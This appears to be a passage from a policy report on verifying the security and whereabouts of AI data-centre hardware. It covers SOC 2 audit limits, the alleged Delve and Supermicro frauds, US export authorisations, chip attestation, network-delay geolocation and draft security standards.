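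Under A1.1, EdgeConneX monitors power use with its own software, EdgeOS. A-LIGN asked the compliance manager about the monitoring and looked at the settings and an example alert. Under A1.2, the company states that its sites have backup batteries, generators, smoke detectors and sprinklers, and that it maintains this equipment at least once a year. A-LIGN observed the equipment and inspected maintenance reports. Under A1.3, the company tests its recovery plan every year, and A-LIGN read the plan and the test records.

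These checks depend heavily on paperwork. Uptime Institute's consultants watch staff cut the power to see whether the generators start, whereas the SOC 2 auditor reads a report by the people who serviced the generators. But the SOC 2 auditor asks for new maintenance records at each audit, while Uptime's certificate for a constructed facility can be based on a single visit many years ago. A host that had stopped servicing its batteries would find it hard to obtain another clean SOC 2 report, even if it still held a Tier IV certificate.

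### What a sample can miss

Auditors seldom check every record. Schellman says it uses professional judgement to set the size of each sample, considering the failure rate it expects and the rate it could tolerate. Neither Schellman nor A-LIGN gives its sample sizes, so customers cannot work out how much assurance a clean result provides.

Suppose that security staff fail to cancel 5% of badges on time, and that the auditor examines 25 departures at random. Each record has a 95% chance of being in order, so the chance that all of them are is:

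0.95^25 ≈ 0.277

The auditor would therefore miss every failure and record no exceptions about 28% of the time. Reducing that risk below 5% would require a sample of 59 records. The next table gives the chance of a clean result at other failure rates.

| Share of removals that fail | Sample of 25 | Sample of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78% | 55% |
| 5% | 28% | 5% |
| 10% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 0.4% | Under 0.1% |

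If an auditor finds no failures among 25 random records, a reader can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 11%. In practice the auditor also has other evidence. A quarterly review of access lists should catch many of the badges that staff forgot to cancel, so if the auditor has tested those reviews too, the reader has more assurance than the sample alone provides.

Sampling is most useful for catching carelessness, because a careless company repeats its mistakes. It is a poor defence against someone who needs only one failure. If a company should have cancelled 500 badges and an insider deliberately kept one former colleague's badge active, an auditor who samples 25 of the 500 has a 5% chance of picking that one. A sample of 25 can also cover at most 25 of EdgeConneX's 54 sites.

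The auditor draws the sample from a list that the host supplies. Schellman obtained lists directly from the computer systems whenever possible, which makes it harder to leave a name out by accident. A dishonest host could still delete a record before the system produced the list, and no sample of any size could then include it.

### The carve-out chain

Most hosts depend on other companies, so the auditor has to decide how to treat those suppliers' controls. Under the inclusive method, the auditor examines the supplier's controls together with the host's, which requires the supplier to cooperate. Under the more common carve-out method, the auditor leaves those controls out and makes the opinion explicitly conditional on them working.

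An AI organisation's report may therefore contain almost nothing about the building that houses its computers. In METR's report, for instance, physical security is the responsibility of its cloud provider, AWS. METR reads AWS's service-auditor reports and considers the risks at least once a year, but METR's auditor, Insight Assurance, did not evaluate AWS's controls. A cloud provider that leases its data halls could similarly carve its landlord's controls out of its own report.

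EdgeConneX, used here as an example of such a landlord and not as METR's actual one, in turn relies on two contractors, IES Commercial and Salute, for security staffing and monitoring. It has nearly 200 employees, fewer than four for each data centre. A-LIGN carved out both contractors, so it tested the PIN system, the mantraps and the visitor log but not the contractors' own controls. In its report, EdgeConneX expects the contractors to restrict physical access to authorised people, which is the central requirement of CC6.4.

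EdgeConneX monitors these contractors by reviewing their output reports, talking to them and watching for customer complaints. A-LIGN also inspected risk evaluations for a sample of important vendors. These checks might reveal that a contractor often leaves shifts unfilled, but an output report is unlikely to show that a guard let a friend in at night. For better evidence, a customer would have to ask the contractor for its own service-auditor report. If the contractor hires some guards through an agency, that report might contain another carve-out.

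Digital Realty lists no suppliers whose controls it needs to keep its promises. Its own controls cover contractors' badges as well as employees', and Schellman tested them on that basis. This makes the report more complete for customers, although it does not show whether Digital Realty employs its guards directly.

Hosts also assign some duties to their customers. EdgeConneX lists eight controls that its customers should operate, which include supervising their own staff, making their own backups, planning for an outage, reporting suspected breaches, and restricting the transmission, movement and removal of information. Digital Realty's report lists no controls that customers must operate, but the company lets each customer name the people who can approve access to its space. If a developer's employee approves a badge for a thief, guards who follow the rules will let the thief in.

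A developer that collected a report from every company in the chain would still have to reconcile the periods the reports cover. If the cloud provider's report ends in September and the landlord's ends in April, five months of the landlord's operations are missing. Companies commonly cover such a gap with a "bridge letter", an unaudited statement from management that nothing important has changed.

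### What the tests do not reach

Neither colocation report includes a test of whether tenants' chips are genuine, which firmware they run or what they compute. Digital Realty's description excludes its customers' systems. A-LIGN inspected EdgeConneX's master list of system components, but those components belong to EdgeConneX, as do the laptops and servers that its antivirus software protects. These limits exist because a landlord has no login to its tenants' machines, and most tenants would object to any other arrangement.

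The landlord could count equipment as it enters and leaves, though neither company lists a control for this. If the technician from the hypothetical site took servers out of one of Digital Realty's buildings, the cameras would record it. But the company might keep the footage for only 90 days, and nobody would have a reason to watch it before then unless the tenant noticed the loss.

An appendix to Digital Realty's report, which Schellman did not examine, shows the gap. In it, the company matches its controls to those in NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue that includes a control on the delivery and removal of equipment. For that control, the company lists its doors, approved access requests, cameras and a policy on wiping storage media, but no log of what came in and went out.

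Theft of model weights falls into a similar gap. Under CC6.7, a company should restrict the movement and removal of information, which would include someone carrying out a drive of model weights. Both companies declared the criterion "not applicable" because their services do not involve moving information. EdgeConneX assigns the responsibility to its customers in its list of controls that they should operate. This is a fair division of labour, but a developer who relies on the data-centre company's report for protection against theft is relying only on the company's control of physical access.

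EdgeConneX does collect one kind of evidence about its tenants' activity by monitoring electricity use on individual circuits in real time, which could reveal when a hall full of chips is busy. A-LIGN tested this monitoring as a way to manage capacity, so the report contains no readings.

A cloud provider's report could go further, because the provider controls the servers. Management writes the controls, so it could include a check of every machine's firmware, or a reconciliation of serial numbers against purchase records, and ask the auditor to test it. The trust services criteria allow such controls but don't require them. Insight Assurance examined METR, whose whole business is AI, against the same general criteria that apply to any software company. The criteria date from 2017, with guidance that the AICPA revised in 2022, and none of their five categories is specific to AI.

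A safety auditor might not be entitled to rely on either report. Both restrict their use to customers, prospective customers, business partners, those parties' own auditors, and regulators with enough knowledge to understand them. Digital Realty's report adds that any other reader "may not rely on this report" and acquires no rights against the company or Schellman. A government inspector would probably qualify, but an independent research group without a contract would not.

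### ISO/IEC 27001

Many hosts also hold an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. This international standard covers a company's information security management system, which is how it identifies risks, chooses and checks controls, and corrects problems. An outside certification body audits the system, usually returns each year for a shorter visit, and renews the certificate every three years. The company selects controls from an annex to the standard or adds its own, and must explain any annex controls it leaves out.

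The certificate is short and public, so a customer can easily confirm that a host is certified, but it doesn't show how the auditor tested the doors or whether any badge removals failed. SOC 2 reports are long and confidential, but a Type 2 report is more useful for judging the evidence. The certificate may be enough for someone who wants to know whether a company manages security in an organised way. Both audits depend on a scope that the company defines and on samples of its records.

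### The Delve allegations

A SOC 2 report provides little assurance if the auditor did not do the testing. In March 2026 an anonymous customer accused Delve, a start-up that sells software for preparing SOC 2 audits, of fabricating evidence and writing the auditors' conclusions itself (deepdelver, 2026, *Delve*). According to the accusation, Delve generated identical reports for all its customers, and the audit firms signed them without checking the evidence independently. More than 99% of Delve's customers over six months had allegedly used one of two firms. Before the accusation, hundreds of Delve's customers had received an email saying that a publicly accessible spreadsheet had exposed their audit reports.

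Deepdelver describes an almost effortless process. Delve's software supposedly gave customers ready-made minutes for board meetings that had never taken place, three security incidents for a simulation, and ten standard risks. It could also publish a web page listing a customer's security measures before the customer had done any work. Delve first asked for $15,000, then came down to $13,000 on the sales call. It dropped the price to $6,000 once it realised the customer might really go to a competitor, and the final offer included ISO/IEC 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. When customers asked about the leak, Delve's leaders denied everything, according to deepdelver, and the company attributed such claims to jealous competitors.

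This accusation comes from an unhappy, anonymous customer, not from a court, a regulator or the AICPA. The customer published links to the leaked spreadsheet and reports, so other people can check whether the texts match. Outsiders will find it much harder to establish what the auditors looked at and what Delve's staff knew. The audit firms' working papers would be the best evidence on both points, and a court or licensing board could demand them.

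Similar wording is weak evidence of fraud on its own. Accountants use standard language for the opinion, the list of responsibilities and much of the description. Reports from A-LIGN and Schellman, different firms with different clients, share whole passages, including the statement that controls "cannot rise above the integrity and ethical values" of the people who run them. Identical facts, such as the same incidents at unrelated companies, would be far more damaging. So would conclusions that existed before the customer had submitted any evidence, which are part of the accusation. Using software to prepare for an audit is also normal. METR lists Vanta, another compliance platform, among its tools. But the auditor loses independence if the platform, which the audited company pays, decides what the auditor will conclude.

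Several safeguards are supposed to prevent this. Only a licensed accounting firm can issue a SOC 2 report in the United States, and a state board can withdraw the licence. Professional rules require the firm to be independent of its client, both in fact and in appearance. Firms that do this work also undergo peer review, normally every three years, in which another accounting firm examines a selection of their audits that must include SOC work. Peer review is better at finding thin documentation than convincing forgeries, and a new firm could issue hundreds of reports before its first review. The firm under review also generally chooses and pays its reviewer, which creates the same conflict of interest that exists between auditor and client.

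The accusation has a small direct connection to data centres. deepdelver names Duos Edge, which operates small data centres, among the customers with identical reports, and presents Delve's customers in general as having been misled. The accusation does not extend to EdgeConneX, Digital Realty or their auditors. It matters more broadly because a data centre's customers cannot tell from a clean table of results how thoroughly the auditor tested, since a careful firm and a negligent one would both write "No exceptions noted".

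Unlike customers of a software start-up, customers of a data centre can visit and check some controls themselves. A tenant who walks through the entrance can see whether the mantrap exists and whether anyone asks visitors to sign the log, so it is risky for a host to claim either falsely. Cancelled badges and risk assessments are harder to check in person. For those, a customer can look up the audit firm's licence and latest peer review, then ask which sites the auditor visited, how many records it sampled and which controls never operated during the period.

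## Dummy servers and US export rules: checking that the chips are there

A company needs a US licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, to China. Sellers and officials therefore visit some buyers in other countries to check that the equipment is still there. In a criminal case in New York, prosecutors allege that smugglers filled warehouses with imitation servers for inspectors to count, which goes further than the invented paperwork Delve was accused of.

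### The Supermicro indictment

The indictment, which prosecutors unsealed on 19 March 2026, names three people connected with Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company, sat on its board and ran business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Supermicro is not a defendant. The company said in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that the alleged conduct broke its policies and that it was cooperating with investigators.

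The main official account is *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. Everything in it is an allegation. Liaw and Chang allegedly directed executives of a Southeast Asian firm, named in court papers only as Company-1, to order servers as though for the firm's own use. The servers often went from the United States through Supermicro's facilities in Taiwan to Company-1, and a logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. Company-1 allegedly bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. At an assumed price of $300,000 for a server with eight chips, that would be about 8,300 servers and 67,000 chips, nearly seven times as many as at the hypothetical site.

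About $510 million worth of these servers allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. The United States was then planning to require licences for AI chips going to Southeast Asia as well. According to Business Standard's *US charges Super Micro co-founder with smuggling AI chips to China*, Liaw wrote to a Company-1 executive in January, "We need to speed these up before May 13!"

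Supermicro's compliance staff noticed the growing orders, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to the summary of the indictment in NonPro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases so that Company-1 would appear to have enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

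The defendants allegedly placed thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working physical replicas of Supermicro's machines, in the warehouses where Company-1 was supposedly storing its purchases, so that auditors would find servers when they arrived. Supermicro audited one of these warehouses in August 2025. Scannell (2026) reports in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia AI* that Sun allegedly sent photos and videos of the staged servers to one auditor, who was elsewhere, enjoying entertainment at Company-1's expense.

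In December 2025 the Commerce Department came to do its own post-shipment verification, in which an official confirms that exported goods are with the declared user. Before the visit, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked some of the same replicas that the August auditors had come to see. They used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the replicas and their boxes, then repacked the replicas in Supermicro's packaging. Surveillance cameras recorded them, and prosecutors have published two of the images. The prosecutors describe the work as an attempt to pass the inspection, but that doesn't establish whether the official was deceived.

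Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). Sun also pleaded not guilty at that hearing, but changed his plea to guilty in October. Reuters' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* lists four counts: conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. According to UDN's *假伺服器掩護真走私 美超微案中間人認罪 輝達AI晶片違法轉運大陸*, a Taiwanese news report, the court plans to sentence Sun on 8 September 2027, and Chang had not yet appeared in court when Sun pleaded guilty.

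Liaw's trial should begin in March 2027. The court delayed it because a grand jury had demanded documents from Supermicro that might matter to the defence (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*). Prosecutors accuse Sun of staging the replicas, so his plea makes that allegation considerably more credible, but it does not establish what Liaw knew. Supermicro said in August that an independent investigation had found its current senior managers unaware of the scheme. Singapore is also investigating whether companies made false declarations about server purchases. Its Home Affairs Ministry complained in November that Supermicro had given only limited cooperation, which the company disputes, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*.

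### What an inspector can see in a warehouse

A visitor to such a warehouse could count the boxes and read their labels. But to know whether the chips had stayed with Company-1, the visitor needed to establish that the machines worked, that they were the ones Supermicro had sold, and that they would still be there the following month. Each check in the table below comes closer to establishing this, but a dishonest host could still evade it.

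| Check | What it supports | How a host could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Count the boxes | The host has that many boxes | Fill them with replicas |
| Read the serial numbers | Someone had a list of the right numbers | Move or print labels |
| Look at photos or video | The scene existed somewhere | Stage it |
| Switch on a server | That server works | Show the same server twice, or fit cheaper chips |
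| Ask a chip to sign a message | The genuine chip is reachable | Pass the message to a chip elsewhere |
| Do the same with the server cut off from any network | The chip is in the room | Move it after the visit |

Serial numbers are weak evidence that a chip is present because they are not secret. The seller prints them on invoices and packing lists, and anyone with a list can make matching stickers. A secret key that the manufacturer puts inside the chip is much harder to copy, because the chip's owner can use the key but should not be able to read it. An inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. The number is new each time, so replaying an earlier answer doesn't work. This exchange is part of remote attestation, in which a chip gives a signed statement of its identity and the software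 it started with, though an inventory needs only the identity.

Who does the checking matters as much as the method. Supermicro's auditors were checking a customer who was buying billions of dollars of Supermicro's products, and two of the people allegedly deceiving them were a Supermicro board member and a Supermicro manager. The Commerce official did not stand to lose a sale, but even an independent official who relies on labels can count replicas as real servers.

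### Checking 1,000 servers by sample

Suppose a warehouse contains 1,000 servers, of which 200 are replicas with correct labels. An inspector who checks only labels will find nothing wrong, whether they read ten or all 1,000, because the replicas' labels are also correct. Checking more servers helps only if the inspector uses a test that replicas would fail.

A second inspector chooses ten servers at random, powers them on and checks the keys in their chips. The first server is real with a probability of 800 in 1,000. If it is, 799 of the remaining 999 are real, and so on. The chance that all ten are real, so that the inspector misses the replicas, is:

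800/1,000 × 799/999 × … × 791/991 ≈ 0.106

With a sample of ten servers, this inspector has about an 11% chance of missing every replica, and a sample of fourteen would bring that below 5%. Checking ten servers therefore reveals far more than checking 1,000 labels. If the host has replaced fewer machines, the sample must be much larger, as the next table shows.

| Servers tested out of 1,000 | Chance of missing all of 200 replicas | Chance of missing all of 20 replicas |
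|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 82% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 54% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 12% |

The inspector would have to test 138 servers to bring the risk below 5% when only 20 are replicas. Whether that is worth the effort depends on how serious the loss would be. Twenty servers hold 160 chips, and an export official watching for billion-dollar schemes might tolerate losing that many.

The inspector also has to choose the servers. The calculation no longer applies if the host picks the ten or rules some servers out, for example by saying they are awaiting repair. The inspector should also check every chip in each chosen server. Otherwise, a host could remove seven of the eight chips from each of the 800 real servers, sell all 5,600 chips and still pass. Recording the chips' keys stops the host from presenting one chip several times, and comparing the keys with the seller's records shows whether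 the chips come from the right order.

Equipment in storage is awkward to test. Based on the power per chip reported for Colossus 1, a server with eight chips needs about 11 kilowatts, more than an ordinary socket can supply, and it also needs cooling. Testing ten servers one after another would be feasible with a generator or a suitable circuit, but it would take longer than a visual inspection.

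Even a perfect test can only show what was there on the day of the visit. The alleged shipments of $510 million took less than a month, so a host inspected every six months would have time to empty a warehouse and fill it with replicas between visits. Prosecutors say the staging took place before the December inspection, which suggests that those involved knew the official was coming. A surprise visit would have given them less time to stage the replicas.

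### The US authorisation for data centres

The US government has also written a much more thorough scheme for checking compute hosts. A validated end-user authorisation lets a company that the government has vetted receive controlled goods without a separate licence for every shipment. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, extended this scheme to data centres in its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024).

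An interagency committee decides on applications. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, its members include the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and they must agree unanimously to authorise a host. A majority can remove one. The main text of the bureau's rules lets the committee consider whether officials should visit a site before approval, and requires the host to accept visits afterwards.

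Applicants have to describe their site in detail. The list in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* includes:

- the physical and logical security of each location, meaning its guards, locks and cameras as well as its defences against hackers
- the rules on which employees can enter the building or log in
- the network, its suppliers, and the plan for recording and investigating incidents
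- a plan that "describes how much compute is required for the various end uses involved"
- for a host seeking approval in a single country, its current and potential customers, unless the law forbids disclosure
- for the same kind of host, how it can verify that chips have not left the country, "e.g. from the ping times to nearby secure servers"

Unlike most assurance documents, the plan for computing power connects the hardware to its use. If the operator of the hypothetical site declared that answering customers' queries took 6,000 chips, an official could ask what the other 4,000 were for. But the plan is only a declaration, so an official would need some measurement of what the chips had done to find out whether the developer was training a model on them at night.

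Once approved, hosts must report every six months which controlled items they have and when they received them. Hosts with a national authorisation must also list their customers. BIS can request the records and visit the site to review them, but the rule does not require officials to power on servers or check keys. Officials who only compared the inventory with labels could mistake dummy servers for real ones, as the alleged smugglers were counting on. The requirement to let officials in is still valuable because testing the chips requires access to them.

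### Fixed security requirements for validated hosts

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* sets further conditions, many of which are fixed, unlike the controls a SOC 2 auditor tests, which management writes. The server area must not have windows. The site needs either a 24-hour guard patrol or an intrusion-detection system around the perimeter, with a response within 15 minutes. Hosts must meet the controls in NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue, at the level of FedRAMP High, a demanding set of requirements for cloud services that federal agencies use. An accredited outside assessor must confirm this every year.

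Other conditions cover the chips from factory to disposal. The host must agree a shipping plan with the chip supplier, inspect deliveries, and report any theft or tampering within 30 days. It also needs software and hardware that can detect illicit modification, and a verifiable way to dispose of old chips. Twice a year, it must account for its chips at each facility, including any it has lost, moved or resold. An official could compare these accounts with the manufacturer's sales records. This would reveal a purchase the host had left out, but not that a declared server had been replaced with a replica.

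The conditions also cover the theft of model weights. The host must limit how fast data can leave through any interface that reaches the weights. If someone could extract a whole model through an interface in six months or less, the host must restrict that interface to a narrow, well-defined set of requests. For a model of two terabytes, the threshold works out at:

2,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 15,768,000 seconds ≈ 127,000 bytes per second

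That is about one megabit per second, slower than most home internet connections, so the stricter rule would apply to nearly every useful interface.

Some conditions depend on the workload. Without permission, a host may not train the most advanced class of models outside listed allied countries, or for a foreign customer from outside them. It may fine-tune such a model, meaning train it further for a particular purpose, if this takes no more than 25% of the computation used in the original training. To enforce this, officials would need to know how many operations each run used. The host must log usage, but the conditions include no method for finding runs it leaves out.

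The limits on quantity are also hard to check. A company with a universal authorisation, which covers many countries, may place at most 7% of its AI computing power in any one country outside the allied list. Checking that percentage requires a reliable count of the company's chips everywhere, including at sites the inspector has no other reason to visit. A national authorisation has a fixed ceiling for each company and country. The ceiling for late 2026 is equivalent to roughly 270,000 H100 chips, and a company with an undeclared hall could exceed it without changing its reports.

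### Which of these rules apply

The fixed conditions and the split between universal and national authorisations date from January 2025, when BIS issued them as part of the AI diffusion rule, a wider set of licence requirements and limits. In May 2025 the Commerce Department said it would not enforce the rule and intended to rescind it. Business Standard reported that, as of March 2026, the United States required no licence to ship Nvidia's AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. Hosts in those countries therefore had little reason to seek an authorisation that removed the need for a licence.

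The diffusion rule's text nevertheless remained in the regulations. The official online code, eCFR, still listed all the supplements on validated end users in late July 2026, and still included the conditions in Supplement No. 10 in late August. The original data-centre authorisation comes from a separate 2024 rule, so the decision not to enforce the diffusion rule did not in itself abolish that authorisation. Export Compliance Daily (2024) described the 2024 version as already including certifications from the host, reports to BIS, and a ban on moving items within a country except to another authorised site of the same company. The ping-time evidence and the fixed conditions are still in the regulations, but they belong to the part that Commerce said it would not enforce, and it is unclear whether BIS would hold a new applicant to them.

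It is also uncertain whether any data centre has obtained the authorisation. A customer whose host claims to be a validated end user can check the public list in Supplement No. 7 to the same regulations. The scheme may become more attractive again. On 17 November 2026 the Commerce Department said it would restrict shipments of advanced chips to Southeast Asian countries including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

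### Approvals for the Gulf

The United States has approved large exports to the Gulf by other routes. Varma's *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports* reports that G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and Humain, in Saudi Arabia, could each receive the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors. The approvals were conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", a phrase quoted in *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) by the law firm Morgan Lewis. That phrase could mean demanding chip tests or only a half-yearly form, so a reader would need the terms themselves to know who checks the chips, how, and how often.

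G42 has a compliance framework for the chips called the Regulated Technology Environment. According to MEA Tech Watch's *G42 Secures US Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, G42 built the framework itself and aligned it with Commerce Department standards. The framework may well be strict, but the host designed it, as with the controls in a SOC 2 report, so its value as assurance depends on who tests it.

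In July 2026 BIS went further and let G42 and its affiliate Core42 receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence. The final recipient and every end user must be approved entities, but buyers and intermediaries need not be (Akin Gump, *BIS Upgrades the UAE from Country Group D to Country Group A*). UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, can generally receive the chips without a licence too (Squire Patton Boggs, *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE*).

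The approval of G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides otherwise. Until then, a note in the BIS rule allows an approved company to receive chips at any of its addresses in the UAE. This is convenient for a company building several sites, but it makes a later inventory harder than under a licence for one named building, because an inspector must first establish which building should hold which chips.

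### Estimating location from network delay

Inspectors cannot be at every site every day, but a chip that is switched on and connected can answer a message at any time. The delay before the answer arrives puts a limit on how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. In optical fibre, light covers about 200,000 kilometres per second. If a trusted server sends a message and receives the reply one millisecond later, the signal has travelled at most 200 kilometres in total, there and back. The responder is therefore within:

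200,000 km/s × 0.001 s ÷ 2 = 100 km

Real delays are longer because cables bend and network equipment takes time to pass messages on, so the responder appears further away than it is. A cheat can add delay but cannot remove the time the signal needs, so the method can prove that a chip is near a server but not that it is far away. Radio signals travel through air about 50% faster than light travels through fibre, so a cautious checker who suspects a private radio link would allow 150 kilometres for each millisecond instead of 100.

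Timing a chip's replies locates it precisely enough for many export questions. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Shenzhen needs at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore over fibre, or 17 over an ideal radio link. A reply within five milliseconds therefore rules out Shenzhen. The method is less useful near a border. If a chip answers a server in Hanoi within three milliseconds, it could be up to 300 kilometres away, which includes parts of China. The checker would need a faster reply, or servers in several places whose ranges overlap only inside Vietnam. Even then, the method cannot show which building a chip is in, so it cannot distinguish a declared hall from an undeclared one next door.

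A fast reply also has to come from the chip to show where the chip is. An ordinary ping is a short message that almost any computer will answer, so a smuggler could leave a laptop in the declared building to answer pings while the servers ran in China. To prevent this, the checker can ask for a signature from the chip's key, as in the warehouse. The laptop could still receive the message first, but it would have to forward it to China and wait for the signature, and the delay would reveal the distance.

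Signing also takes time, and the checker can safely subtract that time only if the chip cannot sign faster. Suppose the whole exchange takes five milliseconds and signing takes four. Subtracting the four puts the chip within 100 kilometres, but if the chip could sign instantly, it could be up to 500 kilometres away. The checker must also know that the trusted server is where it should be and that nobody has extracted the key from the chip, because a thief could put a copy of the key in the laptop.

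The dummy servers in the Supermicro case could not have passed such a test. But the alleged cover story was that Company-1 was storing the servers, and a real server in a box cannot respond either. A missing response would not show whether the machine was in a warehouse in Southeast Asia or disconnected from outside networks in China. A location scheme therefore needs a rule for chips that do not respond, such as a limit on how long a buyer may keep them in storage before an inspector powers on a random sample. Remote checks and inspections would be much stronger together than either alone, since remote checks could cover the running chips every day and inspectors could spend their time on the rest.

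### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The Chip Security Act, which Congress has been considering since May 2025, would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced AI processors and tell the government if they suspect that any have reached a prohibited user. As drafted, the bill allows tracking through facility inspections, company statements, or signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

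These options differ greatly in strength. In the Supermicro case, Company-1 allegedly supplied false documents naming itself as the end user, so a scheme that accepted company statements could have accepted those. The strength of inspections would depend on whether inspectors tested the chips or only read the labels. Signals bound to the chips would be the hardest to fake, but the industry has resisted them most.

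The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, told *MIT Technology Review* in November that Nvidia's representatives had said to him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this", though they had never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions. Foster has an interest in making his bill look workable, but Nvidia's later conduct supports his basic point that tracking is technically possible.

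Nvidia's best-known objection is that hackers could also use any backdoors or "kill switches" built into chips, as its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in 2025. This is a serious argument against a mechanism that could disable a data centre remotely, but a weaker one against a location check, which only requires a chip to respond to a message. Even so, a new channel for messages to every AI chip would need careful design, because thieves could try to use it to steal model weights.

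*MIT Technology Review* had asked Nvidia in October about its Fleet Intelligence software, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its technology to track the location of AI chips. Its trade association had called such a measure potentially infeasible eight months earlier. The requirement could reveal diversions much sooner than a half-yearly inventory. But Nvidia would be checking its own customers, as Supermicro's auditors checked Supermicro's, and an outside party would want to see how Nvidia handles a large customer whose chips stop responding.

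The bill moved forward soon afterwards. The Senate had already included it and two other measures on chip exports in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cites unnamed people who said that on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to put all three in the final package, and that the text had changed little. Both chambers still had to pass the package before the Chip Security Act could become law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

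Even a reliable location check would not stop Chinese companies from renting computing power in data centres abroad, as they already do. Every chip can stay at its declared address while a barred customer trains a model on it. Another bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Commerce Department regulate such rentals. According to Morgan Lewis, BIS already addresses remote access when it licenses certain chip exports to China, by requiring the recipients to screen their own customers. That screening establishes who has an account, but an inspector would need evidence from the machines themselves to know what the customer runs on them.

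## Draft security standards for AI data centres from NIST and the SL5 Task Force

The fixed conditions in the US export rules draw on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote for information systems in general. Two drafts from 2026 deal specifically with AI data centres. NIST's draft covers the computing environment. The other, from a nonprofit called the SL5 Task Force, sets out how to build and run a site that might withstand the most capable foreign intelligence services.

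### The NIST catalogue and FedRAMP

SP 800-53 sorts its controls into families such as access control, personnel security, and physical and environmental protection. Many controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. One requires interlocking doors but lets each organisation decide where to put them. A host could fit them at the front entrance, leave an ordinary lock on the loading dock, and still satisfy the control.

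Governments and customers can narrow these choices. NIST publishes baseline sets of controls for systems where a security failure would do low, moderate or high damage. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services for federal agencies, builds on these baselines and fills in many of the values they leave blank. An accredited outside assessor then tests the controls. But the approval covers only the cloud service the host submitted, so a training hall outside that service may follow different rules.

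An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system by filling in blanks and adding guidance. Both 2026 drafts take this approach, though NIST's is not yet an overlay.

### What existing standards miss

In February 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, published *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, which compares widely used standards such as SP 800-53, ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 with the needs of a data centre that trains leading AI models. The foundation considers these standards effective in their intended environments, but finds that none was designed for AI training.

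Network security usually focuses on traffic entering or leaving a data centre, because a firewall at the boundary can inspect it. During training, accelerators inside the building exchange enormous amounts of data over connections that have no inspection points. Monitoring tools that work in an office network may not keep up. Stopping a run to investigate an alarm is also expensive, because thousands of chips sit idle.

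Baseboard management controllers are another weak point. These small processors inside servers let administrators remotely restart the machines, change their start-up settings and update their firmware. They work independently of the server's operating system, so security software running there may not notice an intruder who uses them. Anyone who broke into the network that links the controllers could potentially reach all 1,250 servers at the hypothetical site.

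Firmware, the low-level software built into hardware, creates a similar problem. Accelerators, network cards and switches all run their own, and malicious firmware can survive after an administrator wipes the disks and reinstalls the operating system. Few companies make this equipment, so buyers have little power to demand better protection.

The foundation also finds that training checkpoints, which are portable copies of the model, have too little protection. An attacker could steal one, or alter it so that training resumes from a corrupted model. Standards for ordinary data centres also rarely include adequate protection against spying through electromagnetic emissions. These protections are largely confined to buildings that handle classified information.

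Emissions are mainly a building problem, because shielding has to go into the walls, doors and cable entries. Weaknesses in power and cooling controls, which the foundation mentions alongside emissions, are also mainly a building problem. Internal traffic, management controllers, firmware and checkpoints belong to the computing environment. At the hypothetical site, the colocation company would therefore have to handle the shielding and the cooling controls, while the cloud provider and the developer would have to handle nearly everything else.

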